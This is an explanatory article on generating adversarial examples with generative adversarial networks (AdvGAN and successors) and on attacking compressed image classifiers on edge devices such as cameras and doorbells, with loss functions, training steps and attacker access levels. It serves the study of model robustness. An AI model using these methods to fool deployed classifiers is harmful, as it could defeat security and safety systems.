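# Adversarial examples made with generative adversarial networks against models on edge devices

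## What is an adversarial example, and what is different about a model on an edge device?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, though a person would still recognise it. In the best-known case, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small to see, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. The change is called the perturbation.

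An attacker can compute a perturbation separately for each image, or train a neural network, called the generator, to output a perturbation for any image it receives. Some generators take random noise as input instead, or output the whole altered image. Many generators come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a method that trains two networks against each other.

An edge device is a machine that runs a model where the data is collected, such as a phone, a security camera, or a microcontroller board in a doorbell. These devices run shrunken models, and an attack developed on a full-size model may not work on them. Researchers have mostly tested generator attacks against models on desktop hardware, while studies on real edge hardware have mostly used other attacks. A success rate therefore means little here unless the reader knows which attack was used and on what machine.

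### How large a change counts

A model assigns a class $C(x)$ to an input $x$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines a targeted adversarial example as an input $x'$ that is close to $x$ and satisfies $C(x') = t$, where $t$ is a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. For example, a targeted attack might make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class counts as success.

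"Close" needs a number. The two usual measures of distance are

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|, \qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}.$$

L∞ is the largest change to any single input value, and L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs. The perturbation bound ε is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen measure, usually L∞.

Digital images commonly store the brightness of each colour in each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A bound of ε = 8/255, about 0.031, lets an attacker move each value up or down by at most 8 levels. A value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and the attacker may change every pixel this way at once. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, call 8/255 the standard setting. Canady, Zhou and colleagues,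 in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems*, give 8/255 to 32/255 as the usual range.

Some papers leave out the division and write the same bound as ε = 8. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the usual bound is 0.3, or about 76 levels. A change that large would be obvious in a photograph, but MNIST images are nearly pure black and white, so the digits stay readable. A useful bound can't go above 0.5, because an attacker could then turn every image into the same flat grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

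L∞ and L2 can disagree about which of two changes is larger. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values each. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of 0.031 and an L2 distance of about 1.74. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by both measures, so it is the smaller change by L2 but about 32 times the larger by L∞. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which measure is best, and note that none matches human perception perfectly.

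Rounding can also damage an adversarial example, because an attack algorithm usually works with continuous numbers, while an image file stores brightness in whole levels. Rounding rarely affects a perturbation of a tenth of the full range, but it can spoil a very small one. Carlini and Wagner repaired such damage by searching over neighbouring whole-number values. In one extreme case, they fooled Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

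Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes matter because their effects add up across many pixels. In their explanation, a unit in a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If an attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε, the sum changes by $\epsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight size, although no pixel has changed by more than 8 levels. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its effects tend to cancel, so the attacker has to find a perturbation that lines up with the weights.

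### The three attacks that later work compares itself with

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, finds the alignment in one step. Training a classifier means reducing a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the output for input $x$ departs from the correct class $y$; $\theta$ stands for the weights. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how the loss responds to each weight, can just as well compute how it responds to each pixel. FGSM keeps only the sign of that response and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

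$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted version, which replaces $y$ with the wanted class $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. FGSM is designed for speed and needs only one backpropagation per image. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early tests at ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered CIFAR-10 images. A slower attack can usually find a more damaging perturbation within the same bound.

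Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the patient version. It starts from a random point within the bound and takes many small steps of size α:

$$x_{j+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_j + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_j, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained their network against PGD with 7 steps of 2 brightness levels each and ε = 8. Seven such steps could move a pixel 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The conjecture is based on experiments and has not been proved, but it explains why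 PGD became the default test of a defence.

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the worst error inside it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round: fix the error and look for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces it. Their L2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} h_i(x') - h_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $h_i$ is the raw score for class $i$ before the network converts scores into probabilities. With κ = 0, the term $f$ reaches zero once the wanted class $t$ catches up with the highest rival score; a larger κ demands a margin. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between a small change and a sure error, and the attack finds it by binary search. When comparing versions of $f$, they ran 20 rounds of that search with 10,000 optimiser steps in each, or up to 200,000 steps for one image. The result is a very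 small perturbation at a very high price. The label "CW" in other people's tables can mean something cheaper: Mądry and colleagues use it for PGD run on this loss within a fixed ε.

### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a way to produce new data that resembles a training set. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into, say, an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real data and not the generator's work. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. The objective is

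$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, over real images $x$ in the first term and over noise $z$ in the second. Training $D$ pushes $V$ up and training $G$ pushes it down. Suppose $D$ outputs 0.9 for every real image and 0.1 for every generated one. Then $V = \ln 0.9 + \ln 0.9 \approx -0.21$. If $D$ can do no better than answer one half to everything, $V = -\ln 4 \approx -1.39$. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that against the best possible discriminator the generator cannot push $V$ below this value, and that it gets there only when generated data follow exactly the same distribution as real data.

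Training alternates between the two networks. Each round first updates $D$ using a batch of real images and a batch of images generated from noise, moving its weights a small step up the gradient of $V$ (or several steps; the original experiments used one). It then updates $G$ using fresh noise, moving its weights a small step down the gradient. Early in training, the generated images are so crude that $D$ rejects them with near certainty. The second term of $V$ is then nearly flat, so $G$ learns very little from it. The usual remedy is to train $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

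The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that real networks don't meet the classical conditions for global convergence. Training them with alternating updates is a practical method with no guarantee of convergence. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021) describe two common failures in *Generative Models for Security*. If one network becomes much better than the other, the gradient shrinks and learning stops. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few outputs that score well and loses the variety of the data.

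Despite the word "adversarial" in its name, a plain GAN produces realistic images, and nothing in its objective makes a classifier misread them. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, give a similar warning about "adversarial training", which means training a classifier on adversarial examples in research on defences but something different in the GAN literature. To turn a GAN into an attack, someone has to add the target model as a third network and reward the generator when that model makes errors. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) did this with a system called AdvGAN, in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*.

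A trained generator makes an adversarial example in one forward pass, without computing gradients or searching. Xiao and colleagues timed the production of 1,000 adversarial examples at under 0.01 seconds for AdvGAN, 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. Three hours per thousand is about 11 seconds per image, whereas a camera running at 30 frames a second captures an image every 33 milliseconds. On these figures, the generator and FGSM could keep up with live video, but the optimisation attack could not. The generator's advantage over FGSM is that it needs nothing from the target model once trained, while FGSM needs a new gradient for every frame. The timings exclude the generator's training, and a total for 1,000 images does not establish the delay for a single frame.

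### What an edge device changes

Canady and colleagues list hardware for computer vision at the edge, such as the Raspberry Pi, the Jetson Nano and Google's Coral USB stick. A data centre has far more computing power, but sending data there and waiting for a reply takes too long for a self-driving car. The devices also cannot simply run the data centre's models. Coral-Pie, a vehicle-tracking system, does not use the object detector YOLOv3 because it was too heavy for the Coral stick. Microcontroller boards have tighter limits on power, size and cost, and most accelerator chips made for this class of hardware accept only low-precision networks, according to Huckelberry and colleagues.

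Engineers shrink a model in three main ways, which they often combine. They can start with a small architecture, such as MobileNet, a family of image networks for phones. One of the models Huckelberry and colleagues attacked is a MobileNet at a quarter of the standard width, which only detects whether a person is in view. Engineers can also prune the model, which means deleting weights or whole channels that contribute little to the output. Finally, they can quantise it, which means storing the network's numbers and computing with them in fewer bits, usually 8 instead of 32.

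Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, describe the scheme that TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones, adopted. A real number $r$, which may be a weight or an intermediate value in the network, becomes the integer

$$q = \mathrm{round}(r/S) + Z,$$

and the software reads it back as $r \approx S(q - Z)$. The scale $S$ is the width of one integer step. The zero-point $Z$ is the integer that stands for exactly 0. Each array of weights and each array of intermediate values has its own $S$ and $Z$.

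If the values in one layer run from −2.0 to 3.1, spreading 255 steps over that range gives $S = 0.02$ and $Z = 100$, so −2.0 becomes 0 and 3.1 becomes 255. Both 0.500 and 0.505 become 125. Differences smaller than a step can disappear, which is one reason to suspect that quantisation might weaken a small perturbation. Rounding also makes the network's gradients zero almost everywhere, which is an obstacle for FGSM and PGD.

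Rounding a network's numbers to 8 bits can cause little loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhao, Liu and Li, 2020) reports 8-bit networks that matched their full-precision versions with a quarter of the memory. Jacob and colleagues found that rounding the weights after training works well enough for large models but makes small ones much less accurate, so they simulated the rounding during training. A network trained this way can differ from its full-precision version in its weights as well as its rounding, so an attacker who develops adversarial examples on the full-precision version is working with a slightly different model from the target.

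### What the attacker can get at

Attacks differ in how much of the target model they require.

| Access | What the attacker has | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, weights and gradients | FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, run directly |
| Semi-white-box | White-box access while the generator trains, none afterwards | A trained generator |
| Score access | Class probabilities for any input the attacker submits | A search guided by small shifts in the probabilities |
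| Label-only access | The chosen class and nothing else | A search along the border between classes, or the training of a surrogate model |
| No access | A guess at the task and the data | Examples made on a surrogate model, in the hope of transfer |

A surrogate model is a model the attacker holds and uses in place of the target. An adversarial example transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was made for. Huckelberry and colleagues call score access "gray-box" and reserve "black-box" for label-only access, while Wiyatno and colleagues use "black-box" for any attack in which the attacker can observe only outputs. The word "black-box" alone in a paper's abstract therefore doesn't show whether the attacker can see scores or only labels.

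Owning a copy of the device moves the attacker up this table. A company that offers a model over the internet can count queries, charge for them or block a suspicious customer, but these measures don't protect a device that the attacker can query directly, such as a doorbell. In the scenario that Huckelberry and colleagues set up, the attacker has temporary possession of a device, bypasses its camera, feeds digital images straight into the sensor connection and reads the predicted class off an output pin. This is label-only access, since such hardware rarely exposes probabilities, but it allows many queries. They report that 50,000 queries take half an hour on the fastest of three boards and 3.4 hours on the slowest. An owner who extracts the model from the device's memory has full white-box access.

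Units of the same product are likely to run the same model, so an adversarial example that works on the attacker's purchased copy should also work on a neighbour's. The vulnerability may also persist, because firmware on many embedded devices is hard or impossible to update. To control the pixels that reach the neighbour's model, the attacker must still either break into that device's signal path or put the adversarial change into the scene in front of its camera.

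### Attack success rate and adversarial accuracy

Researchers report results in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that produce the error the attacker wants. Adversarial accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly. Subtracting one from 100% often does not give the other.

An attack's success rate can be defined in several ways, partly because models make errors without any attack. Huckelberry and colleagues ran PGD on a surrogate and transferred the altered images to an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0%. A paper could accurately report any of three figures as the success rate: the 47.3-percentage-point drop in accuracy; the 62% of altered images that the network got wrong, though it would have missed some of those anyway; or the share of originally correct images that flipped, which was at least 55%.

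Attack success rate and adversarial accuracy differ more for targeted attacks. If the attacker wants a cat classified as a truck and the model classifies it as a dog, the attempt counts as a failure in the attack success rate but still lowers adversarial accuracy. The choice of target class also affects the results. Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest.

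Adversarial accuracy also depends as much on the attack as on the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD, then tested it against several attacks with ε fixed at 8. It scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Each score under attack is only an upper limit on the network's robustness, because a stronger attack may lower the score further.

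AdvGAN's best-known number is easy to mistake for an attack success rate. Xiao and colleagues report success rates for most of their experiments, but they also took first place in a public contest to attack a hardened MNIST model, with "92.76% accuracy". This figure is the model's accuracy under attack, so the winning attack failed on more than nine digits out of ten.

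## How does a generative adversarial network learn to produce adversarial images?

A generator learns to attack much as a classifier learns to classify, except that its loss measures how far its outputs are from what the attacker wants. The generator's output therefore depends on the loss the attacker chooses. AdvGAN's loss includes a term from a discriminator, as in any GAN. An earlier method had no discriminator, so it is a useful starting point for seeing what the GAN contributes.

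### A generator with no discriminator

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network $g$ to turn any image into one that a particular classifier $f$ would assign to a chosen class $t$. For an image $x$, their loss is

$$\lambda\,L_2\big(g(x),\,x\big) + L_2\big(f(g(x)),\,r(f(x),t)\big).$$

The part of the loss multiplied by λ grows as the altered image departs from the original. The rest compares the classifier's output for the altered image with $r$, the output the attacker wants. The weight λ (β in the paper's notation) balances the two.

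Baluja and Fischer build $r$ from the classifier's output for the original image. In an invented example, the classifier gives a handwritten 3 a probability of 0.80 for "3", 0.15 for "8" and 0.05 for "7", and the attacker wants a 7. They raise the value for "7" to 1.5 times the largest probability, here 1.20, leave the others alone, and rescale everything to add up to 1. The result is 0.56 for "7", 0.37 for "3" and 0.07 for "8", so the 7 comes first and the other digits keep their order. They preserved the order instead of asking for 100% "7" because they expected this to distort the image less.

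The classifier's weights stay fixed while the generator trains. Backpropagation carries the error through the classifier to the generator, so the attacker needs the classifier's gradients during training. The attacker doesn't need labelled images, because the loss uses only the classifier's outputs.

On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained ten generators, one for each target digit, against one small classifier, and repeated this for three generator designs and three values of λ. As λ fell from 0.010 to 0.001, the most successful design's average attack success rate rose from 69.1% to 95.9%, and the altered digits looked less like the originals. Because λ penalizes large changes but doesn't limit their size, these rates can't be compared directly with results at a fixed ε.

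Baluja and Fischer's results varied more on photographs. They attacked Inception ResNet v2, then among the best classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 20 generators, one for each combination of five designs and four target classes: binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra. Twelve of the generators rebuilt the whole image, and these fooled the classifier on 56.6% to 92.1% of 1,000 test photographs. The other eight output only a perturbation to add to the image. These succeeded on 43.2% to 85.6% of images for three of the target classes, but on at most 0.2% when the target was volcano, even though Baluja and Fischer had used that class to tune their settings.

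These perturbation-only generators had also come to add nearly the same pattern to every photograph, such as part of a soccer ball in the lower-left corner. A pattern like this is close to a universal perturbation, a single perturbation that works on many different inputs.

Baluja and Fischer suggested that a GAN discriminator might make the altered images more realistic. Xiao and colleagues independently built a system that includes a discriminator. They credit Hu and Tan with using a GAN to make adversarial examples earlier, in 2017, but that method altered malware, not images.

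### The three networks and their losses

AdvGAN consists of a generator $G$, a discriminator $D$ and the target model $f$. The generator takes a real image $x$ instead of random noise and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$, so the altered image is $x + G(x)$. This image goes to both $D$ and $f$. Xiao and colleagues borrowed the designs of $G$ and $D$ from work on image-to-image translation, such as turning a sketch into a photograph.

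The misclassification loss measures how far the target model is from choosing the attacker's class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_f(x+G(x),\,t)\big].$$

Here $\ell_f$ could be the loss used to train the model, with the target class $t$ in place of the correct one. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues instead used Carlini and Wagner's loss with κ = 0, which is the highest score among the other classes minus the score for $t$, or zero if $t$ scores highest.

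The GAN loss is the plain GAN's objective with altered images in place of images made from noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big)\big].$$

The real images come from the same class as the original image, so if that image shows a cat, the discriminator learns to tell altered cat images from real ones. This loss doesn't depend on whether the target model still recognises the cat.

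The hinge loss discourages large perturbations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\,\|G(x)\|_2 - c)\big].$$

It stays at zero while the L2 size of the perturbation is below a limit $c$, which the attacker chooses, and above that it grows in step with the excess. Xiao and colleagues add that such a term can also stabilise GAN training. The full loss is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}.$$

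Training moves $G$'s weights to lower $\mathcal{L}$ and $D$'s weights to raise it. The discriminator's weights affect only the GAN loss.

Without the misclassification loss, the generator could minimize the other losses by outputting zeros. The altered image would be identical to the original, so the discriminator could only guess and the hinge loss would be zero. If the misclassification loss were the only one, the generator could replace every cat with a truck. The weights α and β set the balance between fooling the classifier and keeping the image close to the original. Xiao and colleagues don't give the values they used for α, β or $c$.

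### One training iteration

Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator, as in a plain GAN. One iteration goes roughly like this:

1. Take a batch of images (128 in these experiments), run each through $G$, and add the resulting perturbation to the image.
2. Run the original and altered images through $D$. Move $D$'s weights a small step in the direction that raises the GAN loss.
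3. Run the altered images through the updated $D$ and through $f$, and compute the full loss. Use backpropagation to find how that loss depends on the pixels of each altered image, and from there on the weights of $G$.
4. Move $G$'s weights a small step in the direction that lowers the full loss. Leave $f$ as it was.

The attacker needs white-box access for step 3, because backpropagation has to pass through the target model's weights. FGSM uses the same gradient with respect to the pixels to alter a single image, whereas AdvGAN uses it to train $G$, which can then perturb images outside its training set. After training, the attacker needs only $G$, which is why Xiao and colleagues call the attack semi-white-box.

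In practice, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms in the GAN loss with squared errors, a variant called the least-squares GAN, because earlier work had found it more stable. In its usual form, the discriminator is trained to output 1 for real images and 0 for altered ones, while the generator is trained to make the discriminator output 1 for altered images. If the discriminator outputs 0.3 for an altered image, the generator's penalty is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. Xiao and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.001.

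### One image through the losses

All the numbers in this example are invented. The attacker has a 32 × 32 colour photograph of a cat and wants the target model to classify it as a truck. The model has three classes, and the attacker sets $c$ = 1.2, α = 1 and β = 2. For simplicity, the example uses the logarithmic GAN loss.

Early in training, the discriminator outputs 0.78 for the original photograph and 0.35 for the altered one. The GAN loss for this pair is ln 0.78 + ln 0.65, or −0.68. After the discriminator's update, the outputs are 0.80 and 0.30, and the loss rises to −0.58. The generator's update, which comes next, can't affect the discriminator's output for the original photograph, so only the ln(1 − 0.30) term matters.

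| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's scores for cat, dog, truck | 5.2, 3.6, 2.0 | 3.9, 3.1, 4.4 |
| Misclassification loss | 5.2 − 2.0 = 3.2 | 0 |
| Discriminator's output for the altered image | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Generator's part of the GAN loss | ln 0.70 = −0.36 | ln 0.55 = −0.60 |
| L2 size of the perturbation | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Hinge loss | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Weighted sum | 3.2 − 0.36 + 2 × 0.50 = 3.84 | 0 − 0.60 + 2 × 0.05 = −0.50 |

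Most of the early loss comes from misclassification, so the first updates mainly reduce that. In the later column, the truck score is ahead and the misclassification loss has dropped to exactly zero. As long as the truck score stays ahead, this loss remains zero and doesn't affect training. Reducing the other two losses still makes the change smaller and more realistic. If the perturbation shrinks so much that the cat score catches up again, the misclassification loss returns and counteracts the shrinking.

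With κ = 0, no term in the loss favors a wide margin of misclassification. The generator can end up producing images that the target model only just misclassifies, and a slightly different model might classify some of them correctly. This matters for an edge device, where the model may be a rounded copy of the one the attacker trained against. A larger κ would help prevent this, but would probably make the perturbation larger.

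### The L2 hinge and the L∞ limit

The hinge loss measures the perturbation's L2 norm, but Xiao and colleagues tested their attack under L∞ bounds of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. No part of the loss enforces these bounds. The simplest way to enforce an L∞ bound ε is to clip each value of the generator's output to between −ε and ε.

On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation within the L∞ bound of 8/255 has an L2 size of at most about 1.74. If the attacker clips the output to that bound and sets $c$ at 1.74 or above, the hinge loss is always zero and has no effect.

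With a smaller $c$, the hinge limits how much of the image can change by the maximum amount. At $c$ = 0.87, the generator could change every value by 4 levels without penalty, or change a quarter of the values by the full 8 levels and leave the rest alone. The L∞ bound alone would allow every value to change by 8 levels.

The hinge can't replace the L∞ bound, though. An L2 limit of 1.74 would let the generator turn one black pixel completely white, since changing three colour values from 0 to 1 gives an L2 size of 1.73. The hinge also only penalizes perturbations above $c$, so a generator may exceed $c$ if that reduces the misclassification loss by enough.

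An MNIST digit has 784 values, so the L∞ bound of 0.3 allows a perturbation with an L2 size of up to 8.4. A value of $c$ that works well for one dataset could therefore be useless for another.

### Success rates with semi-white-box access

Xiao and colleagues attacked six undefended classifiers. All the attacks were targeted.

| Images | Target model | Accuracy on unaltered images | L∞ bound | Attack success rate |
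|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model A | 99.0% | 0.3 | 97.9% |
| MNIST | Model B | 99.2% | 0.3 | 97.1% |
| MNIST | Model C | 99.1% | 0.3 | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 8/255 | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 95.0% | 8/255 | 99.3% |
| 100 ImageNet-type photographs | Inception v3 | not given | 0.01 | 100% |

The three MNIST models are small networks used in earlier papers on attacks and defences. The two ResNets are much deeper. Wide ResNet-34 is the more accurate of the two on clean images, but AdvGAN fooled it more often. Two networks are too few to show a trend, but the result shows that better accuracy on clean images needn't bring better resistance to attack.

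The Inception v3 test used 299 × 299 pixel photographs from a 2017 attack competition, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as its target. The bound of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness levels, less than a third of the bound for CIFAR-10. A 100% success rate at such a small bound is impressive, but the test included only 100 attempts. If the true success rate were 97%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 100 would succeed.

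These figures show that a generator can learn targeted attacks on models to which the attacker has white-box access during training. Xiao and colleagues give no success rates for FGSM or Carlini and Wagner's method on the same undefended models, so the figures don't show that the generator attacks them better than those methods do. Their direct comparisons are on models trained to resist attack.

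### What the discriminator contributed

The best evidence that the discriminator helps comes from an MNIST experiment in which Xiao and colleagues changed the loss and kept the bound at 0.3. With the misclassification loss and a plain L2 penalty, the attack succeeded 86.2% of the time. Replacing the penalty with the hinge loss raised the success rate to 91.1%, and the full loss, which includes the discriminator, raised it to 98.3%.

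The gain from the hinge makes sense, because a plain L2 penalty pushes every perturbation towards zero, even those already well within the bound, while the hinge doesn't penalise perturbations below $c$. The gain from the discriminator is harder to explain. Adding it cut the failure rate from 8.9% to 1.7%, although requiring the generator to make the altered images look real might be expected to make the attack less successful. Perhaps the discriminator steers the generator towards changes that look like pen strokes, and the classifier responds more to those than to other changes of the same size. The experiment doesn't test why the discriminator helps.

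The size of the gain is also uncertain. Each loss has a single success rate, with no indication of how much it varied between training runs. The results cover only one dataset, which contains very simple images of digits on plain backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues describe the version with the plain L2 penalty as similar to Baluja and Fischer's objective, but it lacks their method of preserving the order of the other classes, so its 86.2% success rate doesn't show how well an adversarial transformation network would have done.

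To test realism, Xiao and colleagues ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They used the 100 photographs from the Inception v3 test and their altered versions. A worker saw an original and its altered version for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Fifty workers made 500 choices, at most 20 each. They picked the altered image 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

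Xiao and colleagues report a margin of ±1.96 percentage points. For 500 independent choices, the standard error would be about 2.2 points and the 95% range roughly 45% to 54%. People are therefore unlikely to strongly prefer the originals, at least after a two-second look.

The study provides less evidence about the discriminator's effect, because workers didn't see images made at the same bound by FGSM or by a generator trained without a discriminator. Many attacks might pass this test when no pixel value changes by more than two and a half levels out of 255. Workers also didn't see CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 or MNIST digits at 0.3, where the changes are larger and easier to see. The discriminator would matter more at those bounds, but the study didn't measure its effect on realism there.

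### The cost of the speed

AdvGAN's run times exclude the generator's training time, which Xiao and colleagues don't report. Baluja and Fischer say their generators for Inception ResNet v2 took hours to train, while the classifier had taken weeks.

Whether training a generator saves time overall depends on the attack it replaces. The optimisation attack takes about 11 seconds per image, so a generator that takes an hour to train would make up that time after about 330 images. A generator is only 0.05 to 0.06 seconds faster than FGSM per 1,000 images, so it would have to produce at least 60 million images to make up the same hour. Speed alone is therefore a weak reason to choose a generator over FGSM. A better reason is that a generator does not need the target model after training.

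The speed advantage over FGSM also depends on the sizes of the two networks, because FGSM runs the target model, while an attack with a trained generator runs only the generator. Baluja and Fischer therefore expect the generator to be faster only if it isn't much larger than its target. Their ImageNet generators had between 3.4 million and 233.7 million parameters. A classifier designed for a microcontroller can be much smaller, and FGSM needs less computation when its target is smaller. Against such a model, a generator might be the slower attack unless the attacker makes it smaller too.

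### One generator for each class, and often for each model

AdvGAN's generator takes an image as input, but not a target class. The target class is built into the loss during training, so each one needs a separate generator. Covering every target would take ten generators for MNIST or CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. In the Inception v3 test, each of the 100 photographs had a random target class, which would require nearly 100 generators under this design. Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they handled this. They also describe an untargeted version, which pushes the target model away from the correct class and would need only one generator, but they concentrate on targeted attacks.

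A generator's attacks can also work much less well on models other than the one it trained against. Baluja and Fischer's altered digits fooled their main MNIST classifier 82.5% of the time, but fooled four other classifiers only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time. One of the four differed from the main classifier only in its random starting weights, and the attack worked on it 15.7% of the time.

Training a generator against three classifiers at once helped it fool classifiers it hadn't trained against. With λ = 0.005, its success rate was 34.7% on one that shared the main classifier's architecture and 64.1% on another. These rates were still well below the 82.7% to 93.6% it achieved on the three classifiers used in training. Xiao and colleagues attacked hidden models differently, by training AdvGAN against an imitation of the target.

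Neither paper reports a test on an edge device or on a quantised or pruned model. Baluja and Fischer's transfer results give some reason to doubt that a generator trained on a full-size model would work equally well on its compressed version. The comparison is imperfect because networks trained from different starting weights may differ greatly internally, while an 8-bit copy made by rounding a trained network keeps nearly the same weights. The attack therefore has a better chance of working on the rounded copy. The outcome is harder to predict if engineers retrained the copy with simulated rounding.

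## What have later generators changed, and do they still need a discriminator?

AdvGAN needs a separate generator for each target class, and each generator may do badly against any model other than the one it trained with. Researchers have since changed the generator's input, output and internal design. Some recent attacks train no discriminator and rely on a large pretrained image model to keep the results natural. None of the experiments in this section ran on an edge device.

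### Features from the target model as input

Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019), in *AdvGAN++*, replaced the generator's input image with random noise and the output of the target model's last convolutional layer. They expected these internal features to be easier to disturb than pixels. The generator produces the whole altered image from this input. Its loss combines a GAN loss, a plain L2 penalty on the distance from the original image, and the probability that the target model gives to the correct class. Training lowers that probability, so the attack is untargeted.

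Mangla and colleagues report attack success rates of 98.4% on an MNIST network, 97.2% on ResNet-32 and 99.92% on Wide ResNet-34, against 97.9%, 94.7% and 99.3% for AdvGAN. The comparison is unfair to AdvGAN because its two CIFAR-10 figures come from Xiao and colleagues' targeted attacks, which are harder. Mangla and colleagues call their MNIST network C, and Xiao and colleagues report 98.3% for AdvGAN on their own Model C. If these are the same network, the gain is 0.1 percentage points. Mangla and colleagues also give no perturbation bound for their tests, and a looser bound would raise the success rate.

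An AdvGAN attacker no longer needs the target model once training ends, but an AdvGAN++ attacker has to run each new image through the target model's convolutional layers to get its features. This removes the main practical advantage of a trained generator. The altered images also fooled some other models. Those made for Wide ResNet-34 fooled ResNet-32 89.4% of the time, while those made for ResNet-32 fooled Wide ResNet-34 48.2% of the time. Between two small MNIST networks, the rate was 20.2%.

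### The target class as input

*Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduces AI-GAN, short for Attack-Inspired GAN, whose generator takes the target class $t$ as well as the image. Training pairs each image with a randomly chosen wrong class, so a single generator learns to make the classifier label the same cat image as a truck or a frog, depending on $t$. Bai and colleagues credit Mao, Chen and colleagues with an earlier target-conditioned generator, from 2020. AI-GAN's new features are mostly in the discriminator.

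AI-GAN's discriminator has two outputs, or heads. One estimates whether an image is clean or perturbed, as in AdvGAN. The other classifies the image, and training pushes it to name the correct class $y$ even when the image is adversarial. The discriminator maximises the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_D(\text{clean}\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_D(\text{perturbed}\mid x+G(x,t))\big],$$

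$$\mathcal{L}_{C(\text{pert})} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_D(y\mid x+G(x,t))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{C(\text{adv})} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_D(y\mid x_{\text{PGD}})\big].$$

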